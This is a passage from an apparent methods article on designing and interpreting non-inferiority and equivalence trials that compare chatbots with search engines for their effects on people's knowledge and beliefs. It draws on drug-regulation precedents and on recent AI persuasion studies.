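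Even when search helps, M1 limits δ only if researchers claim that the chatbot is better than nothing. Suppose that search raises quiz scores by 1 point and the advisers would tolerate a loss of 2. With δ = 2, a chatbot could pass while leaving people's scores almost 1 point lower than a placebo conversation would. A developer could defend this margin when claiming only that people lose little by switching from search, but not when claiming that the chatbot informs them.

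US regulation of diabetes drugs is a precedent for basing the margin on harm alone. In 2008, after evidence that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks, regulators limited how much a new diabetes drug might raise cardiovascular risk. They used the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The upper end of the 95% interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

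If a drug has no effect on risk, a trial with equal groups needs about 120 events for a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8, and about 610 for the limit of 1.3. Having two limits therefore let companies start selling a drug with evidence from about 120 events, but they had to collect more while patients were using it.

In 2020 the regulators published a draft that dropped both limits. By then, the large trials run under the 2008 rule had not found the feared increase in heart attacks and strokes, and some of the drugs had reduced them. The regulators instead recommended more patients, including people with heart disease and kidney disease, and longer follow-up.

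A regulator could similarly allow a chatbot's release once a trial has ruled out a loss of 5 points, then require a larger trial to rule out a loss of 2. However, a chatbot can reach millions of people before the larger trial ends, and its developer may have replaced the model by then. The larger trial would therefore need a deadline, and the developer would have to keep the tested version available. The later revision is also a useful precedent for starting with a strict rule and relaxing it when the evidence is reassuring.

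### Ways to justify the number

The most direct way to set the margin, δ, is to ask what is the smallest difference that would change the decision. This is often called the smallest effect of interest. Suppose a ministry would issue a warning about chatbots only if they lowered scores by at least 3 points. Then δ should be no more than 3. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and expects a margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

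A margin in points is easier to judge when converted into quiz answers. On a quiz with 20 true-or-false statements and a score from 0 to 100, each statement is worth 5 points. An average loss of 2 points is equivalent to four people in ten getting one more statement wrong, and an average loss of 5 points is equivalent to everyone getting one more wrong. Some statements matter more than others, so researchers may want a stricter margin for a dangerous belief than for the average score.

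For attitudes, researchers can use the effects of political campaigns as a benchmark. Professional canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Campaigns pay for that kind of influence, so a margin of 7 points would mean ignoring an effect they consider worth the money. The EMA's similar rule for drugs is that the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective. A belief trial could likewise set δ well below the effect of the weakest campaign that people would want to regulate. Results from real campaigns make a better benchmark than survey experiments, which guarantee the canvasser an audience, but converting a shift in attitudes into votes takes further assumptions.

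Researchers can also ask a panel to set the margin. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, particularly when clinical evidence is sparse. For a trial on beliefs about vaccines, the panel could include doctors and parents. For a political topic, it would need people from both sides, since a shift that one side barely notices may alarm the other. The panel should see what each margin would mean in practice and choose one before anyone sees the data. A developer's staff are a poor choice because they benefit from a wide margin.

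Panels may want to set a wider margin for a chatbot that has other advantages, such as speed. The FDA says that a larger M2 may be justified if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage, such as greater safety. The EMA does not let researchers widen the margin at the planning stage because of an advantage they only assume. The EMA's position suits chatbot trials better, because researchers can measure any time saved and report it separately, and readers can decide whether it is worth a small loss of accuracy.

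Convention is the easiest way to justify a margin, but also the weakest. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations "small", but small effects can matter. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short warning, either mild or strong, that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The mild warning made the chatbot 23% less persuasive, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, which a margin of 0.2 would treat as negligible. The strong warning had an effect of 0.22, just outside that margin, yet the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

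Margins in medical trials are often wider still. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials. In the 38 trials with a continuous outcome, such as a score, the median margin was 0.42 standard deviations, which would be 8.4 points on the vaccine quiz.

Gladstone and Vach then simulated each trial 10,000 times to see how well its margin kept out inferior treatments. Their middle scenario assumed that 69% of new treatments were worse than the old ones. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse, so passing a test with a typical margin is weak evidence that a new treatment is at least as good as the old one. Many of the inferior treatments in the simulation were only slightly worse, so the result doesn't mean that patients lost much.

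### Margins in recent AI studies

Three recent studies of AI persuasion chose their margins in different ways. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, fixed theirs in advance. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a label saying the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them.

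Without a label, the chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had preregistered an equivalence margin of ±3.7 points for the difference between the AI label and no label. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to +2.08. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the two conditions were equivalent. Disclosing the instructions, by contrast, cut the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points.

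The 3.7-point margin was about 0.15 standard deviations, based on a pilot study's standard deviation of 24.5. This margin made the trial feasible, with 89.4% power if the label had no effect, but that doesn't show that a 3.7-point difference is negligible. A label that reduced persuasion by 3 points would remove almost a quarter of the chatbot's effect, and many regulators would want a safeguard that is so easy to add. The generous margin caused no problem in this trial because the interval excludes a 3-point reduction, though it doesn't exclude a reduction of 1.5 points, or about 12% of the effect.

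In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) set the margin as a share of the original effect. They tested which features of an AI conversation make people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. They then changed one feature at a time, for example by making the AI's replies shorter or by warning people that the AI would try to persuade them. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

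Costello and colleagues calculated that each of the other six versions had at least a 97% probability of keeping half or more of the original effect. They chose the threshold of half after seeing the data. They acknowledge that each comparison had 80% power only for differences of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the original effect.

Their calculation resembles the synthesis method because it combines the uncertainty about both effects in one step. It doesn't need the constancy assumption, since both effects come from the same experiment. A fixed margin of about 5.5 points (half of 10.9) would have been stricter. The version that warned people about the AI's aim would have failed under that margin, because the 95% interval for its difference from the standard conversation ran from −6.1 to +2.5.

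In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, which produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. This supports the claim that the message had at least half the conversation's effect, but not the claim that it worked as well.

The third study shows how much can depend on the definition of a standard deviation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, compared a chatbot with a single AI-written message. They found no significant difference in people's intention to have a colonoscopy or a stool test. After seeing the data, they tested for equivalence with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations and did not establish it for either outcome:

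| Outcome | Margin | Chatbot minus message (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopy | ±3.41 points | −4.52 to +1.89 |
| Stool test | ±4.30 points | −3.05 to +4.82 |

The researchers used the residual standard deviation, the variation left after adjusting for people's intentions at the start. For colonoscopy this was 17.0 points, but the ordinary standard deviation of the starting intentions was 34.4. Using 0.20 of the larger figure would have made the margin 6.9 points instead of 3.4, and the same calculation for the stool test gives 6.6. Both intervals fit inside these wider margins, so the researchers could have declared the chatbot and the message equivalent. A margin in standard deviations therefore needs a definition of the standard deviation, and preferably a figure in points, before the trial begins.

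The trial also had little chance of passing the test its researchers did use. The interval for colonoscopy was 6.4 points wide and the range inside the margin was 6.8, so the observed difference had to be within about 0.2 points of zero for the trial to pass. Sehgal and colleagues rightly said they had not shown the two formats to be equally effective.

Other researchers use a region of practical equivalence, the Bayesian counterpart of an equivalence margin. In the UK trial of chatbots and search, it was ±0.05. Such a region needs the same kind of justification as δ.

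### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Reporting the smallest margin with which the trial would have succeeded is useful to readers who disagree with the researchers' choice of δ. For non-inferiority, this margin is just above the distance from zero to the lower limit of the interval. If the interval for chatbot minus search runs from −2.6 to +1.8, the trial would show non-inferiority with any margin larger than 2.6 points. For equivalence, researchers use whichever end of the interval is further from zero.

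| Comparison | Researchers' margin | Smallest equivalence margin supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI label or no label, effect on attitudes | 3.7 points, set in advance | 2.1 points |
| Chatbot or single message, colonoscopy | 3.41 points, set afterwards | 4.6 points |
| Chatbot or single message, stool test | 4.30 points, set afterwards | 4.9 points |
| Single message or conversation, conspiracy belief | Half the original effect, set afterwards | 5.8 points |

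These figures are rounded up. The first three come from 90% intervals and the last from a 95% interval, so they aren't strictly comparable. With a 95% interval, the figure for the AI label would be about 2.5 points.

This kind of reporting also makes null results more informative. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can detect when someone has altered their internal computations. The models did no better than chance, and Ferrara calculated that any advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points on the study's measure of accuracy. This bound shows, as a report of no significant effect alone would not, that the study was precise enough to rule out even a very small ability of the kind it tested.

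The smallest supported margin should not replace the one set in advance. The EMA points out that drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails. This can raise the risk of false conclusions when a trial then tests other outcomes. A researcher who planned to rule out a loss of 2 points but could rule out only a loss of 4 may also start to argue that 4 was reasonable all along. In that case, the report should say that the trial did not show non-inferiority at the planned δ of 2, and then give 4 as the smallest supported margin.

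## Showing that the trial could have detected harm

Even with a strict margin, a harmful chatbot can pass if something in the trial shrinks the measured difference between the two groups. Suppose half the people assigned to the vaccine chatbot close it and search instead. Both groups then get much of their information from search, so their scores end up close together, and the chatbot may pass even if it misleads the people who do use it. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, because it could miss a harm large enough to matter. The confidence interval doesn't account for this problem, because it reflects only chance variation.

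### Why careless work favours "no worse than"

Many mistakes in running a trial make its groups more alike. Researchers who hope to show that a treatment beats a placebo have good reason to avoid them, and the FDA's E10 guideline credits placebo-controlled trials with "built-in incentives for trial excellence". Non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", as Schumi and Wittes put it, because the same mistakes make non-inferiority easier to show.

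Random noise is an exception because it makes non-inferiority harder to show. Ambiguous quiz questions, for example, make scores more variable, which widens the interval. With 340 people per group and δ = 5, a chatbot that is truly as good as search has a 90% chance of passing if the standard deviation is 20 points, but only 74% if it is 25. A developer testing its own chatbot therefore has a reason to measure scores precisely, but much less reason to check that everyone used the right tool.

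Finding a difference between two treatments proves that a trial could detect one. A successful non-inferiority trial provides no such proof, so E10 calls for evidence that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and that the researchers ran this one well. The evidence from past trials is hard to get even for some established drugs, because effective treatments for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies often fail to beat placebo in well-run trials. Belief researchers have even less evidence from past trials, since search results have changed so much, and will usually need to design the new trial to provide it.

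### What hides a real difference in a belief trial

The most obvious problem is that participants use the wrong tool. Someone assigned to a chatbot can easily open a search engine, and someone assigned to search can paste the question into ChatGPT. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that if only 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of declaring a treatment non-inferior when it is worse by the full margin can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

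Exposure can also be too short. A participant who reads one answer and moves on won't see the mistakes a chatbot makes later in a conversation. Luettgau and colleagues report that people in the UK trial spent an average of 18 minutes researching two topics with a chatbot and 20 minutes with search. That is longer than many people would spend at home, but a single session can't reveal harm that builds up over months, and an immediate quiz can't show which group will forget more.

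Whether a trial can detect harm depends as much on its questions as on the exposure. Had Ash and colleagues asked only basic questions about the voter guide, they would have missed BallotBot's large advantage on in-depth ones. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 on a knowledge test and Google users 12.86, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.069). The reported figures imply only about 15 people per group and a 95% interval for the difference (ChatGPT minus Google) from roughly −2.9 to +0.4, so the data are compatible with ChatGPT lowering scores by more than one standard deviation. Google users did significantly better on two questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Testing questions one at a time produces some false positives, but a total score can hide a real difference when it includes questions that everyone gets right.

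Some differences can't be measured by any quiz. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in which people researched a topic and then wrote advice about it. After using ChatGPT they wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice than after using Google, and readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found it less helpful.

Beliefs may also start too close to the end of the scale for a trial to detect harm. If 96% of participants already believe a rumour, a chatbot that convinces everyone else will raise belief by only 4 percentage points, which is inside a margin of 5. Similarly, a very hard quiz on which people start at 10 out of 100 is fine for detecting learning, because scores have room to rise, but nearly useless for detecting harm, because they have little room to fall.

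Finally, the chatbot may make no mistakes on the topics in the trial. If it gets one topic in fifty wrong and researchers choose four at random, there is a 92% chance that it gets all four right. Some researchers remove errors deliberately. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people remembered more facts about historical events after reading summaries by ChatGPT than after reading expert blog posts or Wikipedia. The researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and the correct answers to make sure the texts contained the same basic facts. That is a sensible way to study whether ChatGPT writes clearly, but the experiment can't show what happens when ChatGPT is wrong. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes a study of young Americans' political knowledge in which the researchers grounded their chatbot's replies in verified sources.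 That study has the same limitation if it is used as evidence about chatbots without that safeguard.

### How 30% non-compliance hides a harmful difference

Suppose people average 66 on the vaccine quiz if they search, 60 if they use the chatbot and 55 if they do neither, with a standard deviation of 20 points as before. The chatbot is 6 points worse than search, so with δ = 5 it should fail. The table shows what happens when some participants don't follow the researchers' instructions.

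| What participants do | Average measured difference | Chance of passing, 340 per group | Chance of passing, 2,100 per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone uses the assigned tool | −6.0 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% of the chatbot group search instead | −4.2 | 7% | 25% |
| 30% of the search group look nothing up | −2.7 | 31% | 96% |
| 30% of each group use the other tool | −2.4 | 39% | 99% |

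In the last row, the chatbot group averages 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 66 = 61.8 and the search group averages 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 60 = 64.2, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.4.

Recruiting more people makes this worse, because a larger trial estimates the diluted difference more precisely and becomes almost certain to pass a chatbot that should fail. The direction of the error depends on what non-compliant people do. If 30% of the chatbot group looked nothing up and everyone else complied, the measured difference would be −7.5, and the chatbot would look worse than it is.

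Researchers can make it harder for participants to use the tool they weren't assigned. *Search or Chat?* (2026) built its own search engine and chatbot into the study website, using results from Brave and a model from OpenAI. Participants can still use their phones, so researchers should also record what participants type and ask them afterwards what else they used, making clear that the answer won't affect their pay. A short practice task can identify people who won't follow instructions, and excluding them before random assignment keeps the groups comparable.

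A pilot study can identify questions to drop because hardly anyone gets them wrong, or because people answer them no better after reading a page containing the answer. To choose topics, researchers can put each candidate question to the chatbot many times before the trial and count its errors. The main set of topics should reflect what people actually ask. A second set, analysed separately, could cover topics the chatbot often gets wrong, to show how much harm its errors cause.

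### Three-arm trials

The best way to check whether search worked in a particular trial is to include a group that didn't search. In a three-arm trial, researchers randomly assign people to the new condition, an active comparator or an inert one. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for drugs that prevent migraine. Many patients improve on placebo, and an established drug may do no better than placebo in a given trial. If so, even an inert pill could look non-inferior to the drug.

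For the vaccine chatbot, the tests would run in this order:

1. **Search against the placebo conversation.** Search should be superior. If it isn't, the trial hasn't shown that it could detect learning, and matching search means little.
2. **The chatbot against the placebo conversation.** The chatbot should also be superior if its developer claims that it informs people. If the claim is only that it does no harm, the test is whether it is worse than the placebo conversation by less than a tolerable amount.
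3. **The chatbot against search.** The lower limit of the interval should lie above −δ.

Researchers can run each test at the usual significance level without correcting for the number of tests, as long as they fix the order in advance and stop at the first failure. If the first test fails, they can still publish all the estimates, but they shouldn't claim that the chatbot is as good as search.

Taylor and Richey used this kind of design to compare ChatGPT, Google and no help in two nationally representative survey experiments with six preregistered hypotheses. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, so the experiments could evidently detect learning. This makes the lack of a substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google more informative than it would be in a two-arm trial, because it is unlikely that both tools were useless. Taylor and Richey also report that engaging directly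 with ChatGPT improved people's comprehension of what they had researched, compared with Google, so their measures could detect at least one difference between the tools.

A finding of "not substantively different" shows non-inferiority only if the researchers set a margin in advance and the interval lies within it. Some of ChatGPT's advantage over no help may also come from time spent thinking about the topic, as in any comparison with a no-contact group. A placebo conversation about something else wouldn't rule out that explanation either.

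The trial has to run all three groups at the same time. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking in the US, randomly assigned 640 people to one of two AI tools or to unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people to do their own searches. This group was similar in age, gender, education and party, but its members weren't randomly assigned to it, and the researchers call comparisons with it "quasi-experimental". The news, the search results or the kind of person taking surveys could have changed between the two rounds of recruitment.

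### Detecting learning and detecting harm

An untreated group shows that a trial can detect learning, but not necessarily that it can detect harm. Taylor and Richey's experiments were not designed to leave anyone misinformed, so they did not test whether the questions would have detected it.

The two abilities overlap when researchers measure benefit and harm with the same questions. If a trial detects that searching raises scores from 55 to 66, it could probably also detect an 11-point drop, provided the scores have as much room to fall. But researchers often need separate questions to measure belief in false claims. A quiz about how vaccines work could capture every fact people learn and still miss a new belief that the vaccine causes infertility.

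Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. When patients on a drug and patients on placebo have equally few heart problems, the drug may be safe or the trial may have been unable to detect the harm. E10 says such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause the side effect as a positive control, an arm that researchers expect to change the outcome.

In a belief trial, the positive control could be the same chatbot instructed to mislead people. Such an arm can work, since Bink and colleagues' deliberately wrong AI summary made people less accurate about medical treatments. If the worry is about attitudes, the model can argue for one side, as Gemini did in Google DeepMind's studies. The interface, time limit and questions should match those in the other arms, because the positive control is meant to test the whole procedure.

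If the misleading chatbot changes beliefs and the ordinary one doesn't, the ordinary chatbot's result is much more reassuring. If neither has a detectable effect, participants may have resisted the false claims, or the trial may not be sensitive enough to detect harm. In the UK research, the persuasive and sycophantic versions of GPT-4o did not differ detectably from the ordinary version in their effect on belief in true and false statements, so comparing them doesn't show whether the measures would have detected harm.

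### How strong a positive control should be

A chatbot that tells people a vaccine contains live spiders might lower their quiz scores by 20 points. With 30 people per group, a trial would detect a loss of that size 97% of the time, but a 5-point loss only 16% of the time. Detecting the effect of such an extreme claim is therefore weak evidence that the trial would detect the effects of subtler errors.

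Heart-safety studies have a well-developed answer to this. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, and so raise the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Regulators worry about increases of around 5 milliseconds. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022) describes two acceptable kinds of positive control:

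- One has an effect clearly above 5 milliseconds, with the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval above 5. If its effect is much too large, researchers can look at times other than the peak, when the effect is closer to 5.
- The other has an effect close to 5 milliseconds, with the lower limit above 0. In this case researchers need a precise estimate of the drug's usual effect.

According to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, the usual positive control is the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which typically lengthens the QT interval by 10 milliseconds or more. Because this effect is so large, showing only that it is above zero would be too easy, so the lower confidence limit must be above 5 milliseconds.

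Whichever kind researchers use, the FDA also expects the positive control's effect to be about its usual size. Belief researchers should adopt this rule because it can expose dilution. If a misleading chatbot usually lowers scores by 20 points but 30% of people assigned to it search instead, the measured fall will be closer to 14. That is still highly significant, so a researcher who checked only for significance would miss the problem. Comparing 14 with 20 shows that the trial is shrinking any effect by almost a third, including any harm caused by the ordinary chatbot.

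The usual effect size has to come from people similar to the trial's participants, because the same kind of chatbot can have very different effects in different places. In election experiments summarised by AEI, an American think tank, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes, while chatbots arguing for candidates in Canada and Poland moved people by about 10. A Canadian figure would therefore be a poor benchmark for an American trial. The 3.9-point effect was also roughly four times the average for traditional political advertisements, so a trial that can detect it might still miss an effect as small as an advertisement's.

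Researchers can weaken a positive control by making it mislead people less often. If a control that misleads every user lowers scores by 20 points, one that misleads a randomly chosen quarter of users will lower the group's average by 5. This also resembles ordinary chatbot errors, which affect only some conversations. However, a weaker control requires a larger sample. Detecting a 5-point difference with 90% power takes about 340 people in each group, or slightly more when the effect varies this much between people. A control that lowers scores by 10 points needs far fewer.

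### The ethics of exposing people to false claims

An inert arm rarely raises an ethical problem in a belief trial. Lev and colleagues object to migraine trials that keep patients on placebo for 12 to 24 weeks when effective drugs exist, but a placebo conversation takes only minutes. An arm that misleads participants is harder to defend, because the researchers cause harm rather than withhold a benefit.

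One reply is that researchers can correct the false beliefs within minutes. After the last question, they can tell participants which claims were false, explain why and link to reliable sources. But a correction doesn't always fully undo a false belief, so researchers should repeat the important questions after the debriefing and report how many people still believe the claims. Debriefing also limits what researchers can measure. In a heart study, they can wait for a drug's effect to fade in order to measure a smaller effect, but it would be wrong to leave people misinformed about a vaccine for a week for the same purpose.

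Another reply is to mislead people only about things that hardly matter, such as which of two obscure rivers is longer. This does little harm if the correction fails, but people have no prior opinion about the rivers, so they may be far easier to mislead about them than about vaccines. Invented products, like the health supplements in Google DeepMind's studies, are closer to real decisions and still safe. Including such a topic alongside a trial's real ones could at least show whether people used the assigned tool and paid attention.

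Some safeguards that Lev and colleagues list for placebo groups apply here too, including explicit consent, the shortest possible exposure and a way to leave early. However, telling people during consent that the chatbot may be wrong is likely to make them more suspicious, just as warnings of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Researchers could instead ask people to agree in advance that the study will withhold some details until the end.

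If no misleading arm is acceptable, researchers have two substitutes. The first is evidence that earlier trials of the same design detected the harm, which E10 sometimes accepts. For a belief trial, the same design would mean the same questions and similar participants. The second is to test a higher exposure. The FDA does not require a separate positive control in some heart studies if researchers have tested the drug at a sufficient multiple of the highest exposure expected in patients, commonly twice. A chatbot trial could similarly include an arm in which people talk to the ordinary chatbot for twice as long, or only about the topics it most often gets wrong. If even that arm shows no loss, a loss under normal use is less likely.

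### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Some people will use the wrong tool however carefully researchers run the trial, so researchers have to decide how to count them. An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, whichever tool they used. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only the people who did what they were asked.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps the benefit of random assignment and estimates the effect of offering people the chatbot. Its weakness in a non-inferiority trial is the dilution shown in the table above. Per-protocol analysis removes the people who cause the dilution, but the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Even a reasonable exclusion carries this risk. Karell and colleagues dropped seven of the 200 people in their first experiment for spending less than 30 seconds on a text of about 500 words. If one text had been much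 duller than the other, this rule would have removed more impatient readers from the group assigned to it.

Regulators want to see both analyses because the two have different weaknesses. Schumi and Wittes report that European guidance requires a drug to pass both, while American regulators promise "close examination" of any discrepancy. Schumi and Wittes think it is better to prevent sloppiness by designing and monitoring the trial properly, with intention-to-treat as the main analysis.

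A trial can pass both the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses and still miss harm. Suppose search users average 66 on the vaccine quiz. The chatbot gives 70% of its users good answers, and they average 65. It gives the other 30% answers so strange that they give up on it, use search instead, and average 66. If they had believed the chatbot, they would have averaged 50. The intention-to-treat difference is −0.7 and the per-protocol difference is −1.0, both well inside a margin of 5. If everyone had stayed with the chatbot, the difference would have been −5.5, which is outside the margin.

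The choice between −0.7 and −5.5 depends on how people use the chatbot at home. −0.7 is a fair estimate of its effect on public knowledge if they also give up on strange answers and search instead, but it greatly understates the harm if they are more trusting when no researcher is about to test them.

Mo and colleagues give an example with simulated data from a trial comparing short and long treatment for pneumonia in 800 patients. A quarter of the patients don't follow their assignment, partly because doctors give sicker patients the longer treatment. The short treatment stays within the 10-percentage-point margin in both analyses. But after adjustment for the doctor and the severity of the disease, the death rate is 11.4 points higher with the short treatment (95% interval 3.2 to 19.5).

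The adjustment they use, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to compliant participants who resemble those who didn't comply. It works only if researchers have measured whatever caused people to switch. In a chatbot trial, that would include prior knowledge, trust in AI and the quality of the answers each person received. Mo and colleagues recommend planning an adjusted per-protocol analysis whenever researchers expect at least 5% of participants not to comply.

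Another method, instrumental variable estimation, divides the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in chatbot use between the groups. In the last row of the earlier table, 70% of the chatbot group and 30% of the search group used the chatbot, so the estimate is −2.4 / 0.4 = −6, the true loss. The interval also becomes 2.5 times as wide, so with 340 people per group it would extend about 7.6 points on either side of the estimate. The trial would then almost certainly fail to show non-inferiority, which is the correct result. The method assumes that assignment affects scores only through the tool people use, and it isn't valid if they switch to something outside the trial. It also estimates the effect on people who follow their assignment, so it can't recover the 5.5-point loss in the example of the strange answers.

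Non-compliance is common enough in medical trials that these analyses are worth planning. Mo and colleagues reviewed 100 non-inferiority trials published in five leading journals between 2017 and 2019. In 38 of them, more than 10% of participants had not followed their assigned treatment. Researchers declared non-inferiority in 86 of the 100 trials.

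## Reading the result: the UK trial of chatbots against search

Researchers can choose a sensible comparator and margin, run a trial carefully and still misinterpret the resulting interval. In the UK trial of chatbots against search, Luettgau and colleagues drew a conclusion that doesn't follow from their results. Readers can check this because the team set a margin in advance and published its intervals.

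### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin. That difference could lie in either direction, so researchers test two claims:

- The AI condition is worse by δ or more (d ≤ −δ).
- The AI condition is better by δ or more (d ≥ +δ).

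If the researchers can reject both claims at the 5% level, they can declare equivalence. Statisticians call this method two one-sided tests (TOST). Non-inferiority needs only the first test.

Suppose the vaccine trial has 340 people per group and the chatbot users score 1.5 points lower than the search users. The standard error is about 1.53 points. With δ = 5, the observed difference of −1.5 is 3.5 points above −5, or 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.01). It is also 6.5 points below +5, or 4.2 standard errors (p < 0.001). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the two tools are equivalent at this margin.

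Checking whether the 90% interval, here −4.0 to +1.0, lies between −δ and +δ gives the same answer. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the tests and the interval "a single decision expressed two ways". The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction, and a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5% instead of doubling, because the true difference can't be below −δ and above +δ at once. The 95% interval that the EMA asks for corresponds to running each test at 2.5%.

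The values −δ, 0 and +δ divide the scale into four zones, and each end of an interval falls in one of them. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* sets out the ten possible positions, three of which show equivalence.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below −δ | Below −δ | Worse by more than the margin |
| Below −δ | −δ to 0 | Worse, perhaps by more than the margin |
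| Below −δ | 0 to +δ | Undecided, though not better by more than the margin |
| Below −δ | Above +δ | Undecided in both directions |
| −δ to 0 | −δ to 0 | Equivalent, but slightly worse |
| −δ to 0 | 0 to +δ | Equivalent |
| −δ to 0 | Above +δ | Non-inferior, perhaps better by more than the margin |
| 0 to +δ | 0 to +δ | Equivalent, but slightly better |
| 0 to +δ | Above +δ | Better, perhaps by more than the margin |
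| Above +δ | Above +δ | Better by more than the margin |

The AI condition is non-inferior in the last six rows, where the interval's lower limit is above −δ. An ordinary test would find "no significant difference" in the four of ten rows where the interval includes zero, but only one of those four shows equivalence.

### The Bayesian rule

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible difference was before the trial. It then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior, which describes how plausible each difference is after the trial. Researchers usually summarise the posterior with a 95% highest-density interval, which contains the most plausible values and has a 95% probability of containing the true one.

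The rule for equivalence is similar to the one above. If the whole interval lies inside the region of practical equivalence, the researchers accept that the difference is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, they conclude that the difference matters. Otherwise they should withhold judgement, including when the interval is so wide that it extends past both ends of the region.

*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticises this rule and proposes a repair. Highest-density intervals can change when researchers express the same quantity on another scale, for instance as an odds ratio instead of its logarithm. This weakness matters little when the posterior is roughly symmetrical.

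Bayesian methods don't make equivalence easier to show if researchers hold all methods to the same standard. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated a large simulation study after adjusting three methods to have the same maximum rate of false positives. Two one-sided tests, the Bayesian interval rule and a method based on Bayes factors then missed true equivalence almost equally often.

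Without that adjustment, the prior can make a large difference. Suppose the chatbot users in the vaccine trial score 4 points lower than the search users, again with 340 people per group. The ordinary 95% interval runs from −7.0 to −1.0, so the trial fails to show equivalence at δ = 5. If the researchers had instead used a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the posterior estimate would be about halfway between 0 and −4, because the prior is about as precise as the data. The interval would then run from −4.1 to +0.1, which is inside the margin.

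A prior centred on zero is cautious in a trial that aims to show a benefit, because it makes a benefit harder to show, but in an equivalence trial it favours the conclusion the researchers hope to reach. The prior in this example puts 95% of its probability within 3 points of zero, so it would meet the rule for declaring equivalence without any data.

Kim, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement*, measured this effect in simulated trials of small changes to a health programme, such as the wording of a reminder. A trial could stop and declare equivalence once there was a 95% probability that two versions differed by less than 1 percentage point. When the versions were identical, 25.5% of trials declared equivalence with a very broad prior, 45.7% with a prior that made differences above about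 5 points unlikely, and 70.5% with one that made differences above about 2 points unlikely. All three priors were centred on zero.

Equivalence was the right answer in those trials, but the same pull towards zero occurs when one version is worse. Researchers can check for this by simulating trials in which the chatbot is worse by exactly δ and counting how many pass. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) includes recommendations on this kind of check. A simpler safeguard is to also publish the result under a broad prior.

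### "No difference" from a p-value of 0.55

Many researchers skip these rules and take a non-significant result to mean there was no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles. They estimated that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding contained this error.

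*Search or Chat?*, a recent study, tested its researchers' prediction that people would learn less from a chatbot than from a search engine. The 194 participants used one or the other to look into a debated topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Afterwards the researchers counted the new arguments each person could list and scored the reasoning behind each person's opinion from 0 to 4.

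| Outcome | Chatbot | Search | p | Chatbot minus search (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 | 0.55 | +0.19 (−0.4 to +0.8) |
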